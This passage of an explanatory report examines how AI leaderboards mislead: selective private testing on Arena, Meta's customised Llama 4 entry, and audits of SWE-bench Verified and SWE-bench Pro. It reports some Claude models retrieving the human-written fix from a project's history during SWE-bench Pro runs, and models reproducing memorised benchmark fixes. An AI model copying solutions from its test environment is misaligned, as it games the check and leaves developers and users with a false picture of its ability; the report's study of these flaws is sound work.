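| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
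| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When one model leads another by 10 points, users prefer the higher-ranked model in about 514 of 1,000 votes. Few people would notice that difference in everyday use.

The table applies to answers that are similar in style. Users tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena estimates the effect of style and removes it from the ratings. Arena has done this by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Giving each model a single rating is also a simplification, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that single ratings fit the votes less well when models are closely related.

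A rating also contains chance error. Against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate after *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is roughly 347/√*n*, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### The private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million comparisons, which Arena calls battles. The records ran from January 2024 to April 2025 and covered 243 models from 42 providers. To look for private tests, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the website in the first three months of 2025.

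The researchers traced 27 anonymous models to Meta and 10 to Google. All of Meta's were on the site in March, just before the company released Llama 4. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic labs. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

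Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than they expected. Arena now sells tests to the labs it ranks.

### Why the best of several scores too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1,060, but luck in the votes gives it either 1,050 or 1,070 with equal probability. A company that tests it once and publishes the result will get 1,060 on average. If the company secretly enters two identical copies and publishes the better score, it gets 1,070 unless both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average rises to 1,065. With ten copies, it will get 1,070 almost every time, even though the model hasn't improved. This is another case of the winner's curse, in which all the contestants belong to one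 company.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the real Arena website without telling the operator that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 17-point gap between the copies is ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct. Each interval extends about 20 points in both directions, so if these are 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap is about 15 points, nearly as large as the gap itself.

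But the researchers were objecting to the noise. A company benefits from it if it can hide the lower of two scores. At this level of precision, the better of two identical copies of a model would score about 6 points too high on average. LMArena showed that the ratings were working as designed, but that doesn't make it fair to let a company choose which rating to publish.

The researchers also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap is more than twice its standard error, so users probably did prefer one version. If so, the company gains partly by finding a version that users like, and this gain won't disappear as more votes come in.

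### How large the boost is

The dispute over the size of the boost began with a simulation, for which the preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures. In a summary box, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score.

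The higher figure probably comes from an earlier version. LMArena had complained that the researchers simply drew the numbers in the original plot from a bell curve centred on 1,200, with an arbitrary spread. The main text now describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry ratings, and gives the 50-point figure. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives no size for the gain, so the 100-point figure should not be treated as an established result.

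LMArena's complaint about the spread still matters for the 50-point gain. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The rest of the spread must come from real differences between the variants, unless each variant receives far fewer votes.

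*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, separates these two sources. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the luck is a statistical problem. It simulated the luck alone, starting from real Arena data, and found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Other estimates support a figure of about this size. The rough formula for the standard error gives 14 points for the best of 50 equally good variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) projected a boost of 10 points for the best of 27 variants with 3,464 votes each, the median number at launch. With a median of only 163 votes per model, the estimate was 45 points.

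LMArena is therefore right about how much luck can raise a score, as long as each variant gets thousands of votes. Its current policy requires only 1,000, although LMArena says models typically get more. At 1,000 votes each, the rough formula gives the best of 50 variants a boost of about 25 points.

These estimates treat each variant's luck as independent, which is reasonable on Arena because different variants are tested with different prompts and voters. When variants of one model are tested on the same fixed questions, they share much of their luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants may in that case be equivalent to only 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar their scores are.

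### What 11 points can buy

Eleven points is worth less than two percentage points of win rate, but it can be worth several places in the ranking. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard published by Arena (2026) began like this:

| Place | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 |
| 2 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 |
| 3 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 |
| 4 | Meta's Muse Wonder | 1,512 |
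| 5 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 |

An extra 11 points would put Argon ahead of Carbon, or lift Muse Wonder from fourth place to second. The models from fifth to fifteenth place were within 14 points of each other, so the same boost would raise the fifteenth model to the sixth model's score. The overview showed no confidence intervals that might have warned readers about this. In an earlier Arena snapshot, taken before the Gemini 4 models joined, Claude Fable 5 led by one point.

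None of this is evidence that any of these companies gained 11 points by selection. The figure assumes 50 variants, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many each company tried.

LMArena's other defence is that fresh votes soon remove the bias. If luck adds 11 points to a rating based on 3,000 private votes, another 3,000 votes will on average halve that error, and 30,000 fresh votes will reduce it to about one point. The defence is sound for anyone who looks at the leaderboard months later, but much weaker at launch, when the developer announces its rank and newspapers report it. Before the dispute, LMArena could list a model once it had 2,000 votes since the start of testing, so a launch score could be based entirely on votes cast while the developer was choosing among variants.

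### Llama 4

The Llama 4 episode involved a more serious problem than luck, because the model ranked on Arena was not the one that people could download. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in early April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's leaderboard in second place, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meta had customised the ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters.

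LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could see what voters had preferred. It also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its policy.

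Meta said it experimented with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. In an interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit". According to the passage that Branford and Kraft quote, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun's account is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers, but it suggests that Arena wasn't the only benchmark affected.

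By November 2026 the downloadable Maverick was in 260th place out of 427. Most of that fall is due to the arrival of newer models, but it also ranked below three older ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two 2024 versions of GPT-4o on the list. The change in how Arena treats style may explain part of this. Still, someone who had chosen Maverick because of its second place would have received a different model from the one that earned it.

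LMArena wrote in its reply to the researchers that any substantial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". That holds only if pleasing Arena's voters counts as an improvement. LMArena thinks it does, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing helps models fit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable when a company picks the version people like best and then sells that version, but Meta gave the public a different one. Even when a company sells the version voters preferred, their votes are evidence of what people enjoy in a chat, which may be of little use to a hospital or a software company.

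### Who could test, and who got the data

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said that large labs tested more models because they developed more, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

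The Cohere figure considerably weakens the charge of favouritism. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, so a small lab that read the existing policy might not have known this. The permission also helps some labs more than others, since a university group with one finished model has no use for 26 more attempts.

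The researchers and LMArena also disagreed about data. When a lab's model takes part in a battle, the lab sees the user's prompt and may learn what users ask for. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected to their figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, saying the true figure was 40.9%.

Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The preprint gives 8.9% of the data as the share for 41 fully open-source models. It lists separately 83 models whose weights anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private, and these received 29.7%. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The imbalance between providers remains, because OpenAI and Google together received slightly more data than all 124 models combined.

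LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This makes sense for a website people visit to use good models, but it also gives the leading labs more data they can use to stay ahead.

To find out how useful Arena data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with the 30% mix and 49.9% with the 70% mix. The researchers describe the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%.

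LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment can't establish a 112% gain on Arena. LMArena is right, and the percentage makes a rise of 26 points sound larger. But rankings on ArenaHard correlate very closely with Arena's, and LMArena itself had published the test. It would be surprising if none of the gain carried over to Arena.

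The researchers see the gain as overfitting, meaning that the model improved on this test but not in general. Their evidence is that scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. This is weak support, because examples of good chat answers wouldn't normally teach a model many new facts. A fairer check would have used other tests of open-ended questions, with prompts from people who don't use Arena.

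The audit's criticism of how Arena retired old models has held up better. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were on the official list of retired models. If users start asking more programming questions, a retired model that is good at programming gets no chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

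### The rules now

In its reply, LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena added a similar label, "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The new label is broader than the promised one because it covers any model that was first tested anonymously. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the label until there are "enough fresh votes" and doesn't give a number.

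The policy also has rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 incident. If a company wants a score on the leaderboard before general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make that model public within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the released model turns out to differ from the tested one.

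Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing in battles, but can adjust this to benefit users or protect the leaderboard's integrity. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an April 2026 version of its policy, gave new and leading models as examples of those it might show more often. Under an older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, labs testing unreleased models would receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current version still provides for sharing conversations with these labs but gives no such limit.

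Arena did not adopt the researchers' two main proposals about private testing, which were to publish every score, including those of rejected variants, and to limit each provider to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or keep the score from being published.

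Arena could remove the luck without banning private tests by basing a new model's public rating only on votes cast after the company had made its choice. Yang and Chen recommend fresh data of this kind as one way to separate selection from evaluation. Arena can already restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason. A new model would have to wait some days or weeks for a reliable rank. Fresh votes wouldn't remove an advantage that came from tuning a model to Arena's users, however, and readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

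## The audits of SWE-bench Verified and its successor

Arena's ratings depend on what voters like, whereas programming benchmarks score a change to a program by whether it passes tests. Those tests can be wrong, for example by requiring something that the task never mentioned. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that many tests on SWE-bench Verified had this fault. It recommended a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

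### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each of the 500 tasks begins with a real bug report or feature request that a human developer has already resolved. The tester restores the project's code to its state before the human fix and gives the model the code and the text of the request. After the model edits the code, software runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model solved the problem. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

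The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and another correct fix may fail them. In one task from the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, a user complained that a program ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls this task nearly impossible.

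To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, each rated independently by three developers. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench then chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Its tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

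Labs had good reasons to adopt the benchmark, since its tasks were real, its grading was automatic, and its new software made it easier to run. OpenAI also used it to track its models' ability to work autonomously, which it treats as a safety risk. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that scores soon appeared regularly in launch posts and sales presentations. OpenAI had warned when the benchmark came out that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

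### The audit of February 2026

In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. If an engineer reported a problem, another team checked it.

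They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated detail of how the fix is written | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task with the first fault, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a task with the second fault, the human developer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

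According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports this for the first two groups, which make up 54% of the audited tasks.

### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%.

If a model scores 80% by solving 400 sound tasks, it has only 18 sound tasks left to solve. A one-point gain is five tasks. If those five are sound, the model has solved more than a quarter of what remained, which could be a considerable achievement. But it might instead have passed five faulty tasks by guessing a function's name or remembering the original fix. The score is the same either way, and its chance error is larger than the gain.

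By the same arithmetic, if the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% came entirely from sound tasks, the number of sound tasks still unsolved fell from about 43 to about 13. That would be rapid progress on the tasks that models could fairly be expected to solve.

### Why the ceiling is only rough

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, averaged over five runs, according to the reference page *SWE-bench*. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty.

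Faulty tasks are not always impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, so it probably knew about the change from its training data.

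The number of faulty tasks also depends on how strictly reviewers judge them. Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, eight months before OpenAI's audit. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. After allowing for faults in tasks that only one or two systems had solved, they estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, which would put the highest achievable score at 90 to 95%.

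OpenAI's audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for these tasks evidently accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. That would make scores too high without lowering the highest score a model could achieve.

### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see each task's description, tests and human-written fix, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

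All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the corrected rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers of the change.

This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the benchmark. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. A model may also have memorized a fix it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI's published evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming.

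Mythos Preview led Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points, and Anthropic says the lead remains after it excludes tasks that showed signs of memorisation. A one-point lead would be much harder to defend this way, because five remembered fixes could account for all of it.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes 1,865 problems from 41 software projects, some public and some private. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

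The same models scored much lower on it:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Difference | 13.1 points | 24.4 points |

The new tasks are also harder, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation. The wider gap between the two models is more informative because it suggests that the older benchmark was close to saturation.

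Scores on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may have come from better harnesses. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness, while the best score in Scale AI's standard harness was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4.

Criticism of SWE-Bench Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task was to let users register without an email address, but the tests supplied an address every time. Another task's tests came from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, and got no reply.

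### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve published another audit of SWE-bench Pro alongside DeepSWE, its own rival benchmark. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked.

SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. VentureBeat also reported that the tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts, roughly the sum of those two rates. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

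Adding the 24% and the 8.5% is correct only if both are shares of all attempts. They could also mean that 24% of the correct solutions failed and 8.5% of the wrong ones passed. In that case, if 500 of the 900 solutions were correct, the tests would have rejected 120 of those and accepted 34 of the other 400, for a total of 154 wrong verdicts, or 17%. Datacurve's summary gives "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which fits either reading.

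On the second reading, if a model really solves a share *p* of the tasks, its expected score is

0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*) = 0.085 + 0.675*p*

A true lead of ten points would then shrink to 6.75 points on the leaderboard. The better model should still lead, as long as the tests err in the same ways for both models.

But Datacurve also found a fault that helped some models more than others. SWE-bench Pro's test environment included each project's full history, including the human fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. These attempts made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The Gemini models retrieved the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Copying could therefore have added about 12 points to a Claude model's score, although Claude might have solved some of those tasks without it.

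The audit covered only 30 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks and relied on an AI judge, and Datacurve had a competing product to promote. However, Artificial Analysis had independently found models copying solutions from project histories and had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scale AI doesn't appear to have published a reply to Datacurve. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluation services to labs whose models it ranks.

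### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

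A model can score above 70% on this benchmark even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

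### OpenAI's interest and the independent evidence

OpenAI had a competitive reason to discredit both benchmarks. Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro also came from an Anthropic model. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro just when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

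But OpenAI was also criticising a benchmark it had helped to create and a successor it had recommended. It said its own models were among those that had memorised tasks. Outsiders had found faults in both benchmarks before OpenAI published its audits, so readers don't have to trust the company to accept its basic complaint.

The exact numbers are less certain. Brand and Denain's highest estimate for SWE-bench Verified was about 50 faulty tasks, compared with OpenAI's 82. METR, which tests AI models, differed from OpenAI even more. In a study published two weeks after OpenAI's audit, it assumed that the automatic tests never reject a solution the project's maintainers would accept, and called this assumption "fairly reasonable". Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit. In 2024, however, it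 had released all the developers' ratings.

### Public grades and audit trails

Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks and publishes a grade for each. Stewart (2026) announced the auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. In the same publication two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new grades, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch AI hadn't been given enough information to reach a verdict on four other benchmarks.

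The grade for SWE-bench Verified is "Flawed", although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still cites the group's earlier estimate that only 5 to 10% of tasks are faulty. The label is a useful warning for people who will never read an audit, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular lead would remain without the faulty tasks.

Ganhotra proposes a fuller remedy, which he calls "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

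A separate score for the sound tasks could change which model ranks first. Suppose model A solves 390 of the 418 sound tasks on SWE-bench Verified and passes 14 faulty ones, while model B solves 398 sound tasks and passes two faulty ones. A leads by 80.8% to 80.0% on the full benchmark, but B leads by 95.2% to 93.3% on the sound tasks alone.

If a benchmark's makers publish a detailed audit trail that lists the hidden requirements of each test, the list may end up in training data and help later models pass. Ganhotra's summary doesn't address this risk. The makers could reduce it by giving the details only to outside auditors and publishing just the second score.

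Ganhotra wants the same standard for labs' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not describe the tasks or how they were checked, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4.6-point gain came from sound tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* no longer lists any version of SWE-bench in its main index. The index measures programming with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's work.

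## Reviews of what benchmarks claim to measure

An audit can show whether a benchmark grades answers correctly, but a benchmark with a perfect answer key may still lack construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure what it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity because they test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. AI researchers have borrowed it because qualities like "reasoning" and "intelligence" can't be observed directly either.

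### From a mathematics score to "reasoning"

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score is good evidence that it can solve problems of this kind. Its developer may go further and claim that the model reasons well, meaning that it has an ability that explains the score and should also help it with other tasks. The developer may also claim that the model will be useful to accountants. But accountants also deal with missing receipts and forgetful clients, so a model could reason well and still be little help to them.

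A benchmark score alone doesn't show that a model can reason, because a model that saw the problems in training may answer them without reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that GSM8K also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly and still fail because it multiplies wrongly. They suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the grading software calculate the result.

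If GSM8K measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests, a pattern psychologists call convergent validity. Its scores should correlate less with scores on tests of something else, such as history facts, which they call discriminant validity. If two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.8 across many models, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with a history test, the results are consistent with a distinct reasoning ability. If all three correlations are 0.8, the tests may simply be measuring how large and well trained the models are.

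Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### The 2021 case against "general" benchmarks

Researchers treated high scores on ImageNet and on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that no dataset can represent such a general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which people made it. The paper compared the two benchmarks to a museum that the Muppet Grover visits in a 1974 children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

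They also objected to how researchers chose the tasks. A test of general ability should draw its tasks from a theory of that ability, they argued, but benchmark makers often used whatever was easy to get. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff had already complained that "legions" of her colleagues competed to classify the irises and mushrooms in the UCI repository, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

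Raji and colleagues found it somewhat ironic that general benchmarks brought back grand claims. The common speech recognition tests of the 1980s were meant to replace grand theories with the practical question of whether a program could transcribe speech.

Nobody has defined the range of tasks that general language understanding covers, so nobody can check whether a benchmark samples that range fairly. This is a stronger objection than the fact that benchmarks are finite. A driving test covers only a few roads, but an examiner can still learn something from it about how the candidate will drive on others. Raji and colleagues accepted that benchmarks are useful and objected mainly to calling them general.

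### What the reviews found

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers say what they are measuring. They used a keyword search, a language model and human reviewers to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 benchmark papers. A group of 29 experts then answered a standard set of questions about each paper.

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 445 papers |
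|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions counted in the first figure, the reviewers considered 47.8% contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake, since people disagree about what counts as "harmlessness", for example. But readers need to know which definition a benchmark uses before they can interpret a gain.

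The figure for evidence of validity is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured what users want. All the percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it doesn't show how common these weaknesses are in launch announcements.

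*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews published criticism of AI benchmarks. The researchers started from Raji and colleagues' paper, followed its references and the later works that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant paper they found. They found about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including weak construct validity. Because the review included only works that mainly criticise benchmarks, it is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how often those problems occur.

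One of its examples is a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the program had learned to recognise the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The score was accurate for the original X-rays, but the program would have been much less useful for undiagnosed patients.

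Developers can also relabel a benchmark after it is published. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral were among the developers that listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can therefore report an improvement in programming as a gain in reasoning.

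Baack and colleagues also read the papers behind five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. GPQA Diamond, the test in this group that developers highlighted most, consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions. Its makers wanted hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a different purpose from ranking models by general ability.

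### Whether the labels match the scores

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, the difference should appear in benchmark scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what the benchmarks' makers said they measured. They dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

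Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as how often a right answer received a higher prediction than a wrong one. Using separate scores raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 1.1 points for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so the difference in labels had no visible effect.

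Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers graded by a language model.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what they claim to. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. A company could therefore report less bias when its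 new model has only become better at reading.

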